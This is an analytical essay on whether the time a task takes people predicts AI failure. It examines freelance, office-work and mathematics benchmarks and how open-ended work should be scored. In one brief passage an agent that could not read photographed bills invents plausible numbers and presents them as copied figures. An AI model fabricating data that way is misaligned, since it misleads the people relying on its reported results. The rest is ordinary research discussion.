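
The reported times follow a log-normal distribution (their logarithms form a bell curve), so the ratio of the mean to the median determines their spread. A mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5 imply a standard deviation of about two doublings, so the middle 80% of projects take between 2 and 65 hours. With about 200 timed projects and a pass rate of 15.8%, the 95% margin of error on a fitted slope would be roughly ±0.2 per doubling. For GPT-5.5, which passed fewer projects, it would be about ±0.3.

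METR's typical slope of 0.6 is far outside those margins. If it applied here, Fable 5 would pass more than a third of the two-hour projects and only about 3% of the 65-hour ones. But the data cannot distinguish a slope of zero from the 0.08 that Mertens and colleagues found in their survey.

Errors in the freelancers' reported hours would flatten the curve, but the prices suggest a limit on how much. Mazeika and colleagues found a correlation of 0.785 between the logarithms of price and hours, so price accounts for 62% of the variation in hours. Random errors in the hours could not produce a correlation with price, so at least 62% of the variation should be real, and a true slope of 0.6 would still appear as 0.37 or more. This limit fails if freelancers worked out their hours from what they had charged, because the two figures would then share errors.

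On SWE-Lancer, a job's price did not predict success. Prices track hours fairly well on the Remote Labor Index, so a weak link between price and hours is a less convincing explanation for the SWE-Lancer result. However, clients may price software repairs differently from design work.

As in the worker survey, evaluators may miss more flaws in longer work. In the 2025 evaluations, judging a project took 11.4 minutes on average, with a recommended maximum of 20, whereas experts grading a GDPval task for the first time took 109 minutes. A quick evaluator may notice an ugly logo but miss a wrong measurement on the ninth sheet of a building plan. Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every pass in the first round, when there were only a handful, but doing so gets harder as scores rise.

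Finally, the mix of work may hide a real effect of length. Suppose a model passes 50% of short coding projects and 30% of long ones, but only 5% of short 3D projects and 2% of long ones. If coding makes up 20% of the short projects and 45% of the long ones, the model passes 14% of all short projects and about 15% of all long ones. Its overall curve is nearly flat even though length makes both kinds of work harder. If coding instead made up more of the short projects than of the long ones, the pass rate could fall as it does on GDPval even if length had no effect.

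Comparing projects within each category would settle this, but the Remote Labor Index is too small for that. Its 240 projects cover 23 categories, so an average category has about ten projects, and Fable 5 succeeded on one or two of them.

### Similar hours, very different scores

GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% of comparisons on GDPval and passed 2.5% of projects on the Remote Labor Index. The median human time is 5 hours for GDPval and 11.5 hours for the Remote Labor Index, a difference of only 1.2 doublings.

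The log-odds are about 0.9 for a score of 71% and about −3.7 for a score of 2.5%, a gap of about 4.6. At METR's slope of 0.6 per doubling, the extra hours would account for 0.7 of the 4.6, or about a sixth. At the slope from the worker survey, they would account for about 2% of the gap. Human time would explain the whole gap at METR's slope only if the typical freelance project took nearly 200 times as long as the typical GDPval task, or around 1,000 hours.

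Two other benchmarks, APEX-Agents and KNOWS, make human completion time look even less useful for comparing scores. APEX-Agents consists of tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and KNOWS is Gill and colleagues' set of web research tasks. The table orders all four benchmarks by human time. The scores come from different months, so they don't show which benchmark is hardest today.

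| Benchmark | Average human time | Usual output | What counts as success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | Text answers | An AI judge checks the answer against a list of facts | 30% (February 2026) |
| KNOWS | Over 2 hours | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | The deliverable passes every check | 2.7% (September 2026) |
| GDPval | 7 hours | Reports and office files | An expert prefers it to the human's work or calls a tie | 74% (February 2026) |
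| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | Video, 3D models, images, audio | A reasonable client would accept it | 15.8% (July 2026) |

The most obvious difference between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index is the kind of file. GDPval is mostly research and writing, which suits language models, while the Remote Labor Index is mostly visual or audio work. The Remote Labor Index also excludes content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects, so some of the gap comes from choosing work that is hard for models. APEX-Agents also revised tasks to make them harder for models, which may help explain its low score on fairly short tasks with text answers.

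The agents' software and time limits also affect their scores. In the first tests on the Remote Labor Index, some agents had an hour per project and few relevant programs. By July 2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticized the work before submission. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% reflects these changes as well as better models. But the changes to the setup can't explain most of the gap with GDPval. According to Brand and Burnham, Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% after the evaluators had extended the time limit and installed more software.

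In one respect, GDPval has a stricter acceptance standard than the Remote Labor Index, so this difference doesn't explain the low scores on the Index's freelance work. A deliverable that is usable but slightly worse than the expert's loses on GDPval but can pass on the Remote Labor Index if a client would still accept it. When other experts re-rated a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables on GDPval, they judged about 29% bad or catastrophic, about half acceptable but weaker than the human version, and the rest better than the human version. Grading only on usability would have raised GPT-5's GDPval score and widened the gap between the two benchmarks.

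The Remote Labor Index is stricter about completeness. Evaluators could reject a project as soon as they found one fatal flaw, and a freelance deliverable often has several parts that must all work and match. Of the AI deliverables in the 2025 evaluations, 36% were incomplete, 18% had corrupted files, and 15% had inconsistencies, such as a house whose appearance changed between views.

That resembles software, where one fault can fail the whole program, so by the serial-steps argument success should fall steeply as projects get longer. The flat curve suggests that most failures are not random slips that accumulate over a long project. An AI system that cannot produce a usable 3D model will fail a two-hour 3D project as well as a 60-hour one. The most common problem, found in 46% of deliverables, was poor quality.

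AI's ability to work with one format can also improve suddenly. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 0.84 on a test of reading printed sheet music for string quartets, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.19. The time a musician needs to copy out a quartet had not changed. A project that involves reading sheet music may therefore have become much easier for AI, while other projects that take people just as long stayed as hard as before.

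### Where the work goes wrong

KNOWS shows how much a score depends on how success is defined. The average task has about 25 checks, such as whether a slide's title is dark orange or its bullet points match the source. The best agent, Perplexity's Comet browser running Claude Opus 4.7, passed about 65% of the checks on an average task. It passed every check on only three of the 110 tasks, all documents, and on none of the 45 spreadsheets or 40 slide decks.

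If the checks were independent, an agent would need to pass each one 97% of the time to complete half of the tasks. The checks are also imperfect. The programs and AI judges that carry them out agreed with a human expert on 82 of 100 sampled decisions. If they wrongly failed 18% of correct steps, a perfect deliverable would pass all 25 checks less than 1% of the time. Their error rate on correct steps may well be lower, and Gill and colleagues adjusted the checks until deliverables made by people passed. Even so, the true success rate could be higher than 2.7%.

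Gill and colleagues argue that agents have more trouble organizing information than finding it. Comet passed 83% of the checks that needed an exact match, such as a particular value, but only 65% of those on the position of elements and 61% of those on the structure of the deliverable. Most of the structural failures came from versions of a single slide task. But Comet also had trouble with search, failing about a third of the checks on finding information, close to its overall failure rate.

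On slide tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 12.5% of the checks when it was given only a text description of the screen, and 48.9% when it was also given screenshots. The tasks, and therefore their human completion times, were the same in both conditions.

In GDPval, GPT-5 originally looked at images of its finished files in only 15% of cases. Patwardhan and colleagues told it to convert every page to an image and inspect it, which raised that share to 97%. The share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. Together with other changes to the instructions, the inspection step raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 percentage points. In another experiment, they cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the reference files. GPT-5 did worse, although the job was the same.

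Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, compared how people and AI agents do the same work. They chose 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, and hired three qualified people for each. Software recorded every click and keystroke and took screenshots. Four agent set-ups then attempted the same tasks. The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the humans', though the models are now old.

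The agents wrote programs for almost everything, including logos and slides, where people mostly used visual tools. Wang and colleagues therefore sort tasks by how easily a program can do them. A program can easily clean a spreadsheet with 10,000 entries, which is tedious for a person. But one agent that had to copy figures from a few photographed bills, a trivial task for a person, could not read them and invented plausible numbers instead. Judged by human completion time, copying the bills would be the easier task, even though it was harder for the agent.

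In one data analysis task, an agent got stuck looking through folders for the right files. When a person found the files for it, the agent produced a correct spreadsheet and finished the analysis 68.7% faster than a human working alone. One short step had kept the agent from completing the task, which an estimate of the total human time would not show.

The number of steps a task takes also depends on who does it. People took an average of 981 recorded actions per task and agents took 34, partly because an agent can enter a whole file in one action. Agents also differ from each other. On GDPval tasks, Artificial Analysis (2026) counted 24 turns per task for GPT-6 Astra and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1, where a turn is one round of the model acting and getting a result. If each turn carries some risk of failure, the same task gives each model a different number of chances to fail, even though its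 human completion time is the same.

### Time compared with type of output

On the Remote Labor Index, human completion time explains almost none of the variation in success that the benchmark can detect. On GDPval it explains some, but nobody has published how much. Differences in human time account for about a sixth of the gap between GPT-5.2's scores on the two benchmarks if METR's slope applies, and less if the slope is flatter. Output type better explains much of the rest, but it is confounded with how the benchmarks' creators chose tasks and defined success.

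Results on GDPval also suggest that hours alone are not enough to measure a task's difficulty. GPT-5 did best on plain-text deliverables, while Claude Opus 4.1 did best on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides. If difficulty depended only on hours, the stronger model should lead on every kind of file. Patwardhan and colleagues warn that the kinds of file also come from different occupations, so the change in which model leads may partly reflect the subject of the work.

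Success also varies between occupations. The best models in the original GDPval paper came close to matching experts in government, retail and wholesale trade, while all models did badly in some other sectors. The results for single occupations are much less certain, because each has only five graded tasks. If a model either always won or always lost on a given task, an occupation with a true win rate of 50% would have a standard error of 22 percentage points. Differences in human time might explain some of the variation between occupations, but the paper charts win rates separately by occupation, file type and human time.

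More recent tests of professional work don't fill the gap. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available points on average. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, there were 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. That is far too few to estimate a slope. OpenAI's launch tables for GPT-6 Astra give a single percentage for each benchmark, such as 41.4% on AutomationBench and 50% on a set of internal design tasks.

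No benchmark of professional deliverables has published a fit that includes both human time and type of output. Such a fit would give each type of output its own starting level:

log-odds of success = level for that type of output − slope × log₂ of the human time

The levels would measure how much types of output differ at equal human times, and the slope would measure how much human time matters among similar deliverables. Adding a term for each occupation could separate the effect of the work's subject from the effect of its format.

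GDPval is the best place to test whether human completion time predicts a model's success on professional deliverables. With one result per task and a success rate of 74%, its 220 graded tasks would estimate the slope of success against completion time to within about ±0.2. That is precise enough to detect a slope of 0.6, as METR found, but not the survey's 0.08. Using all 1,320 tasks would reduce the margin to about ±0.08, before allowing for differences between types of output. At 109 minutes per comparison, experts would need about 2,400 hours to grade all of them once for a single model.

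## Does solve time predict which mathematics problems AI fails?

Mathematics contests produce plenty of data on how many people solve each problem, but almost none on how long they take. AIME contestants get three hours for 15 questions, and the organizers see only the final answers, so they don't know how long anyone spent on a given question. Most of the evidence in mathematics therefore compares AI failures with how many people solve a problem, or with experts' opinions of how hard it is.

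### Contest times built from difficulty

METR's assumed times for Mock AIME, a practice version of the AIME contest, come from Thomas Kwa, who had taken the AIME four times. He estimated how contestants should divide their three hours. If the times add up to three hours and are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, they run from about 5 to 24 minutes. After the correction for human failures, the last question counts as a four-hour task, which is longer than the whole exam.

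The organizers arrange the questions roughly from easy to hard, and the assumed times rise in that order while success rates fall. The steady slope that METR found on Mock AIME therefore mainly shows that models fail later questions more often, which would be true whether or not those questions take longer. The size of the slope also depends on the assumed times. If the log-odds of success fell by 3.4 between the first question and the last, the slope would be 0.6 per doubling of time with the corrected times and about 1.5 without the correction.

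The times for MATH, the school competition benchmark, have a similar problem. METR used Kwa's attempts to estimate a range of times for each of the benchmark's five difficulty levels, so a question's assumed time depends on how hard someone had already judged it to be.

Time limits also make some problems hard for people in a way that may not affect a model. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay by a former olympiad medallist, argues that the main idea in an AIME question is almost always obvious to someone who has seen enough similar ones. The hard part is finishing the calculation correctly in about 12 minutes.

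### Human scores and AI scores on the same problems

Researchers can test whether the problems people find hard are also hard for AI, even without data on solve times. *How Hard is Math?* (Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman, 2026) does this with 360 problems from the Putnam, a contest for university students in the United States and Canada. Experts had placed the problems at levels 7, 8 and 9 on a ten-point difficulty scale. The levels correlated strongly with contestants' scores (0.80). For six AI models, level had correlations below 0.10 with measures such as answer length, and accuracy was about the same at all three levels.

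Comparing those correlations exaggerates the difference between people and models. A human score averages many contestants' results, while a model's result on one problem is a single pass or fail. If a model's success rate fell from 40% at level 7 to 20% at level 9, its results would correlate with level at only about 0.18. The flat accuracy is better evidence that the levels didn't predict which problems the models failed.

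But that evidence applies to weak models. None of the six was a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem at length before answering. An AI judge marked the answers, and its marks match those of human graders only 86% of the time. On two benchmarks with a wider range of problems, Helzerman and colleagues found moderate correlations between the experts' levels and several of the same measures.

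One of those benchmarks is HARP, which has six difficulty levels and draws on American contests from middle school to the national olympiad. Yue, Madaan and colleagues (2024) tested ten models on it and found that accuracy fell as the level rose for nearly all of them. OpenAI's o1-mini did best on the hardest level, solving 41% of the problems. Llama models did slightly better on the hardest level than on the one below. Yue and colleagues suspect that the problems were in the Llama models' training data, because these models often switched to the right answer without justification.

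Human-written solutions in HARP also get longer as the difficulty level rises. This is consistent with harder problems taking more work, but a solution's length doesn't measure the time someone spent finding it.

### Ratings of research-level problems

The problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, usually take specialists hours or days, according to Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (*FrontierMath*, 2024). More than 60 mathematicians contributed to the benchmark. The problems are new, and each has an answer that a program can check, such as a large whole number. Tiers 1 to 3 range from advanced undergraduate work to early-career research, and Tier 4 contains harder research problems.

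For Tiers 1 to 3, the authors rated each problem from 1 to 5 on how much background knowledge, precision and creativity it required. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* compares these ratings with the results of a Google model that solved 29% of the problems. The last column below shows each correlation as a change in the success rate.

| What the author rated | Correlation with success | Fall in success per standard deviation of the rating |
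|---|---|---|
| Background knowledge | −0.22 | 10 percentage points |
| Precision | −0.24 | 11 percentage points |
| Creativity | −0.09 | 4 percentage points |

The effects of background and precision are large enough to matter, but they leave most failures unexplained. The creativity rating should be closest to the time people spend searching for an idea, but it was the weakest predictor of failure. Epoch AI suggests that knowledge can partly replace creativity, because someone who knows more of the literature has less to invent. It also thinks the authors had trouble applying the ratings consistently.

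Errors in the problems would have weakened all three correlations. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed 12 more, together 42% of the benchmark, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

Even so, some problems were much harder for the models than others. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, ChatGPT Agent solved 27% of Tiers 1 to 3 on one attempt and 49% at least once in 16 attempts. If it had a 27% chance of solving every problem on each attempt, it would have solved 99% of them at least once in 16 attempts. Different models also mostly solved the same problems, so the order of difficulty was similar across models, and the problem authors' ratings captured only a little of it.

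The tiers, which reflect an overall judgment of difficulty, predicted AI failures better at first. Deep Think solved about half of the Tier 1 problems and 10% of those in Tier 4. By mid-2026 the gap between tiers had disappeared for the best model. Claude Fable 5 solved 87% of Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% of Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

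Suppose a Tier 4 problem takes a person six times as long as one from the lower tiers. At METR's slope of 0.6 per doubling of human time, a model that solved 87% of the lower tiers would solve about 59% of Tier 4. The margin of error on Fable 5's Tier 4 score is roughly 10 percentage points, so a drop that large would be detectable. But, as on GPQA Diamond, success rates this close to 100% are poor evidence about slopes.

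Experts also misjudged how soon AI would solve the Tier 4 problems. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) quotes Epoch AI's earlier expectation that AI might not solve some of them for decades. The paper's system solved 23 of the 48 problems in May 2026. By September, AI had solved every problem at least once, with GPT-6 Astra solving the last one, according to Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

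### Problems from unpublished research

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI on problems that researchers have solved in their own work but not yet published. In its second batch, four AI systems had 24 hours to solve ten problems, and 30 mathematicians judged the proofs. The best system solved six, and three problems were not solved by any system (Castelvecchi, 2026, "Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test", *Nature*).

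Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, told Castelvecchi that it was unclear whether the unsolved problems were harder than the others. She thought the unsolved ones tended to be further from anything in the literature, either in subject or in the ideas their proofs used. Johannes Schmitt, a member of the winning team, saw two kinds of failure. Some systems lacked one unexpected idea that the human proof used to close the last gap, while others had the right approach but did not work through all the details. Only the second kind seems to fit the serial-steps argument, in which a longer proof has more chances for error.

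First Proof's organizers limited the length of the human proofs, not the time they took. The limit was five pages in the first batch and eight in the second, according to Moskowitz in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*. The third batch, in October 2026, allowed 12 pages, and the best system solved nine out of ten problems, according to First Proof (2026). GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven, and at least one system solved each problem.

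First Proof could directly test whether human completion time predicts AI failure by asking each author how many hours the proof took. One batch of ten problems would not be enough. If the authors' times varied about as much as those on the Remote Labor Index, the estimated slope would have a margin of error of about ±0.6 per doubling, so a slope as steep as METR's would be barely distinguishable from zero. Four batches would halve the margin. Authors might also find it hard to say when they started, since an idea for one problem often comes out of work on another.

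### Why human hours can mislead

The key idea for a proof can come in the first hour or the fiftieth. Suppose experts have the same chance of finding it in every hour of work, and need ten hours on average. One in ten will find it within about an hour, and one in ten will still be looking after 23 hours, even though they are equally skilled and working on the same problem.

This is much more random variation than METR found in software. The natural logarithms of these times have a standard deviation of 1.28, compared with 0.78 for single attempts at METR's tasks. If two thirds of the problems in a set had true average times within a factor of two of the median, timing one person on each would reduce the measured slope from its true value of 0.6 to about 0.14. To avoid this, researchers would need to time many experts on every problem, which would be very expensive for problems that take days.

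Knowing an earlier result can replace hours of work. One problem Epoch AI gave Deep Think concerns the stack-sorting map, a procedure for rearranging a list. A solver who knows a formula from a 2020 paper needs only a straightforward calculation, while anyone else has to derive the formula. Deep Think sometimes recalled it, although it cited the wrong paper. In another case, a contributor thought the formula behind his problem had never appeared anywhere, but an AI model found it in slides he had written and forgotten.

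Human solve time and AI success therefore both depend on prior knowledge, which can differ between the person and the model even in contests that require no advanced knowledge. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* describes how Grok 4 Heavy made progress on a hard USA Mathematical Olympiad problem by using Gabriel graphs, a construction that probably no contestant had heard of. The model's proof still contained a mistake.

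Long calculations are also easy for models. In one question on the 2025 AIME, a parabola is rotated 60 degrees around the origin, and contestants must find a point where the new curve meets the old one. A clever contestant notices that the rotated curve is also a mirror image of the original, so the point lies on the mirror line. Models usually work out the equation of the rotated curve instead and solve a fourth-degree equation. In a question about random points in a hexagon, Grok 4 calculated a quadruple integral, which Epoch AI thinks a contestant would probably not have had time to do. Shortcuts are valuable to people because of the time limit, but a model that calculates quickly and accurately can solve such problems without them.

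Models can also keep trying after a person would have given up or changed course. Vatter, in *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs*, asked ChatGPT-5-Thinking for a proof he assigns to first-year students. The model wrote a flawed proof, found the flaw, failed to repair it, started again with another approach and succeeded, usually within a couple of minutes. Vatter expects that a person would have sensed that the first attempt was close to working and fixed it.

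A faster version of the same model never completed that proof in dozens of attempts. Some attempts included the false claim that an odd number and an even number can never share a factor (9 and 6 share 3). Yet the faster version gave a good outline of a proof about prime numbers that takes years of coursework to understand, which a teacher would expect to be the harder of the two.

Deep Think showed a similar reversal in 2025. It solved five Tier 4 problems, which can take a researcher days, but failed all ten attempts at each of two problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants have four and a half hours for three problems. In one, a snail has to cross a board with hidden monsters in as few attempts as possible. The problem needs very little background knowledge, but the best strategy is surprising. The other was short only because of the time limit, and it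 was hard for people too, with only 1% of contestants fully solving it.

### Open problems

An open problem has no human completion time, because nobody has completed it. At most, people can know that solving it takes longer than the time already spent, which usually nobody has recorded. The problem's age is a poor substitute, because a famous conjecture may have occupied hundreds of mathematicians while an obscure one of the same age may have had a few afternoons of work. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* announcement of a benchmark of open problems lists how hard people had tried to solve the problems themselves as one of the unknowns about earlier AI solutions.

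In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. His unit distance conjecture was that the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The conjecture stayed open for 80 years, until an OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026.

In July, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, is that if a map built from polynomials stretches volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial map reverses it. The counterexample is an explicit map in three dimensions. A mathematician can check it by calculating the stretching factor and showing that the map sends two different points to the same place, which means no other map could reverse it. This takes minutes with a computer,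 whereas people had failed to find a counterexample for 87 years.

Both conjectures turned out to be false, and people had probably spent much of their effort trying to prove them, so the years they spent are weak evidence of how long it takes to find a counterexample. False conjectures don't explain most of AI's recent success, though. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and in October released results on 372 of them. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems, or about 6% of all those it tried, and each result took roughly three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average.

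All 4,000 problems had been too hard for the people who had tried them, yet the model solved some quickly and failed on most. If OpenAI published the whole list, researchers could at least check whether the model was less likely to solve older problems or those with more papers about them. Age and number of papers reflect how much attention a problem received as much as how long people worked on it, but most open problems have no better record of that time.

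Individual cases suggest that a problem's age is a weak guide to whether AI can solve it. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models on November 20. The hypothesis dates from 1859, more than 50 years before Erdős was born, yet many Erdős problems are still open. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 of these for their interest and difficulty and gave five AI models a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3%, and the other four solved none. The comparison with the Riemann hypothesis is loose because the models and the amount of human help differed.

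The low score also shows how misleading a list of successes can be. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "Successes are announced and failures are not." In August, OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten open problems. The tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000 in total, as quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. That is about $200 per problem, less than the budget with which Astra failed almost all of the Erdős problems.

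### From school exercises to research

Over a wide enough range of solve times, problems that take people longer have been harder for AI. The table shows roughly when models mastered three kinds of problem. The MATH scores come from Helzerman and colleagues, and the contest scores come from Epoch AI's evaluation of Grok 4.

| Problems | Typical human time | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
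| MATH | Minutes | 3–7% (2021) | 95% (2024) |
| AIME and similar contests | About 12 minutes on the AIME | Only the easiest problems (2024) | 88% (2025) |
| FrontierMath | Hours or days | Under 2% (2024) | 87–88% (2026) |

In late 2024, the best models scored over 90% on MATH and under 2% on FrontierMath, a gap of about 6.1 in log-odds. If a typical MATH question takes 3 minutes and a typical FrontierMath problem takes 8 hours, solve time doubles 7.3 times between them, and the log-odds of success fall by about 0.8 per doubling. This slope is at least as steep as METR's in software. Both times are rough guesses, but the slope stays above 0.6 even if a FrontierMath problem takes 20 hours.

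Differences in required knowledge must explain some of that slope. A MATH question needs school mathematics, while a FrontierMath problem may need years of graduate study, and an expert's solve time doesn't include that training. A model that lacks the necessary mathematics will fail research problems however quickly an expert could solve them. Once it has learned enough, the gap between its scores on short and long problems may shrink, which would fit Fable 5's nearly equal scores across the tiers.

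The steep slopes Holmes and Schmitt found on Project Euler are the best evidence that solve time can predict AI failure in mathematics, because the problems all come from one collection. But people solve those problems partly by writing programs, so the result may apply better to computational problems than to proofs that depend on one unexpected idea.

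## What does completion time mean when work has no fixed endpoint?

When work has no fixed endpoint, the human time depends on when the person stopped, which may have been when the deadline arrived, the fee ran out or the client was satisfied. A mathematician can stop once a theorem is proved, but a designer who has drawn a logo could always try another typeface, and a market analyst could always interview one more customer.

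### The quality–time curve

Suppose a café wants a logo, and a panel scores logos from 0 to 100. A skilled designer's logo scores 40 after one hour of work and gains 10 points each time the hours double:

quality = 40 + 10 × log₂(hours)

This is a quality–time curve, which gives the expected quality of a skilled person's work after any number of hours. Turned around, it gives the human time for any standard:

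hours = 2^((quality − 40) / 10)

| Standard | Score needed | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| Good enough for a market stall | 50 | 2 hours |
| Good enough for a shopfront and menus | 70 | 8 hours |
| Good enough for a national chain | 93 | 40 hours |

The numbers are invented, but a lot of creative work probably follows a roughly similar curve, with the early hours adding more than the later ones. The brief and the designer are the same in all three rows, so the logo has no definite completion time until someone decides how good it has to be.

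The stopping point can also depend on money. On this curve, another hour adds about 1.8 points after 8 hours and 0.36 points after 40. If the designer charges $50 an hour, the client should stop paying once an hour adds less than $50 of value. A café that gains $28 from each extra point should stop after about 8 hours, and a chain that gains $140 from each point should stop after about 40. The chain's logo takes five times as long because each point is worth five times as much to the chain, even though the logo is no harder to draw.

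### Why the standard has to be stated

A task's human time and a model's success at it both depend on the standard, so both have to be measured against the same one. Suppose a researcher records 40 hours for the logo because the designer worked for the chain, but counts a model as successful if its logo is good enough for a market stall. The model then gets credit for a 40-hour task by doing work that takes a person two hours. If every task had the same mismatch, the time horizon would be 20 times too long.

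In practice the mismatch would vary from task to task, which flattens the measured slope. Suppose designers are equally likely to stop after 2, 8 or 40 hours, for reasons unrelated to the brief. The natural logarithms of those times have a standard deviation of 1.22, slightly more than the 1.05 for METR's guessed times. If two thirds of the briefs in a set would take between half and twice as long as the median brief at equal quality, the attenuation formula reduces a true slope of 0.6 per doubling to a measured slope of 0.15. In a wider set, where two thirds are within a factor of ten of the median, the measured slope is 0.47.

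The stopping rule can also create a false link between human time and difficulty. Clients who pay for more hours usually expect better work. If graders hold the model to each client's standard, the model will fail more often on briefs with longer human times, even if all the briefs are equally hard.

### Fixing the quality

METR gives its software tasks clear success criteria that a program can check and asks people to finish as quickly as possible, so they have no reason to keep polishing. A panel could set a similar standard for the logo by accepting anything that scores at least 70. The human time is then 8 hours, and the model succeeds if it also reaches 70.

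Setting several thresholds for the same brief produces an ordinary success curve. Suppose half of a model's logos score above 75, and its chance of reaching a given threshold follows a logistic curve with a spread of s points:

log-odds of success = (75 − threshold) / s

The human time for each threshold comes from the designer's curve, so the threshold can be replaced by 40 + 10 × log₂(human time):

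log-odds of success = (35 − 10 × log₂(human time)) / s

The log-odds are zero when log₂ of the human time is 3.5, so the model's 50% horizon is 11.3 hours. The slope is 10/s per doubling, which matches METR's 0.6 if s is about 17 points.

The 10 in that slope is the number of points a person gains by doubling the hours. If doubling the hours gained only 2 points, the slope would be 0.12, even though the model's logos would be as good and as variable as before. A flat slope in a creative field might therefore mean that extra hours add little to people's work. Small improvements in the model would then also change the horizon more. A gain of 5 points in the model's typical score would multiply the horizon by 1.4 if people gain 10 points per doubling, and by 5.7 if they gain 2.

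A quality threshold can serve as the endpoint only if the human time changes with the threshold. Mertens and colleagues tried three quality standards in their survey of workers, but used the same reported time for each task at all three. A superior answer presumably takes a person longer than a minimally sufficient one, so the human times behind their slopes for the stricter standards are probably too short.

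It is harder to find a check that measures what the client wants. A program can count the colours in a logo but can't easily measure how good the logo is. Software has this problem too. METR found that AI agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic checks.

### Fixing the time

Researchers can instead give everyone the same number of hours and compare the results. RE-Bench did this in 2024 with machine-learning research problems, where a better score was almost always possible. With two hours per problem, the best AI agents scored four times as high as human experts. The experts were narrowly ahead with eight hours, and scored twice as high as the agents with a total of 32 hours spread over several attempts. Those agents are long out of date, but the example shows that the choice of time budget can change who scores higher.

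Evaluators still use open-ended competitions. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, in which competitors try to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

With fixed budgets, a natural horizon is the number of hours a person needs to catch up with the model. Suppose a model's logos score 60 after one hour and gain 5 points per doubling, while the designer's score 40 after one hour and gain 10. The designer starts 20 points behind and gains 5 points on the model with each doubling, so they are level after four doublings, or 16 hours. In general,

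doublings until the person catches up = model's lead after one hour / (person's gain per doubling − model's gain per doubling)

If the model gained 6 points per doubling instead of 5, the designer would need 32 hours to catch up. That would double the model's horizon, even though its eight-hour logo would be only 3 points better. If the model gained 10 points per doubling, the designer would never catch up, and the horizon would be infinite. This kind of horizon could therefore grow extremely fast while the quality of the model's work improved steadily.

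A fixed budget also doesn't show whether the work is usable. The model's one-hour logo is better than the designer's, but a client who needs a score of 70 would reject both. And an hour of a model's time is not equivalent to an hour of a person's, since a model can produce far more. Giving both the same amount of money might be fairer, although the result would then depend on wages and computing prices.

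METR's horizon suite combines the two methods for RE-Bench's problems by basing the score a model must reach on the scores people reached in eight hours.

### Comparing with a person's finished work

Judges can also compare the model's work with a person's without knowing which is which, as they do on GDPval. The person's work serves as the standard, so nobody has to define one. But that standard depends on when the person stopped. A model whose logos score about 75 will usually beat the designer's two-hour and eight-hour logos and lose to the 40-hour one. Its win rate on the same brief therefore falls as the designer spends more time.

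A blind comparison can also hide differences in difficulty, because it detects only what makes a task harder for the model than for the person. Suppose another café has a long name and wants a picture of the owner's dog included, which lowers both the designer's and the model's scores by 20 points. The model still wins as often as before, but its typical score has dropped from 75 to 55, so it would now usually miss a threshold of 70.

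An eight-hour horizon would mean something different under each method.

| Method | What an eight-hour horizon means |
|---|---|
| Fixed quality | The model reaches the stated standard half the time on tasks where a person needs eight hours to reach it |
| Fixed time | A person with less than eight hours does worse than the model, and a person with more does better |
| Blind comparison | The model wins half the time against work on which a person spent eight hours |

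A benchmark could measure the quality–time curve directly by giving each brief to three designers, one with 2 hours, one with 8 and one with 40, then having judges score the designers' work and the model's without knowing who produced each piece. The results would support all three methods. Twenty briefs would take 1,000 hours of design work. More designers per budget would be better, since one unusually good designer could distort a brief's whole curve.

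### Tasks that test judgment

METR's November 2026 update included tasks where even recognizing success takes judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR researchers scored the evaluations. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff did not consider any of them useful. The same article reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

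These two results sound contradictory, possibly because they refer to different standards. An evaluation could be competent enough not to embarrass METR and still not be worth running. The article doesn't define the bar or what counts as useful. On a pass-or-fail benchmark, the choice of standard could determine whether Opus 5.5 passes about half the time or never. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

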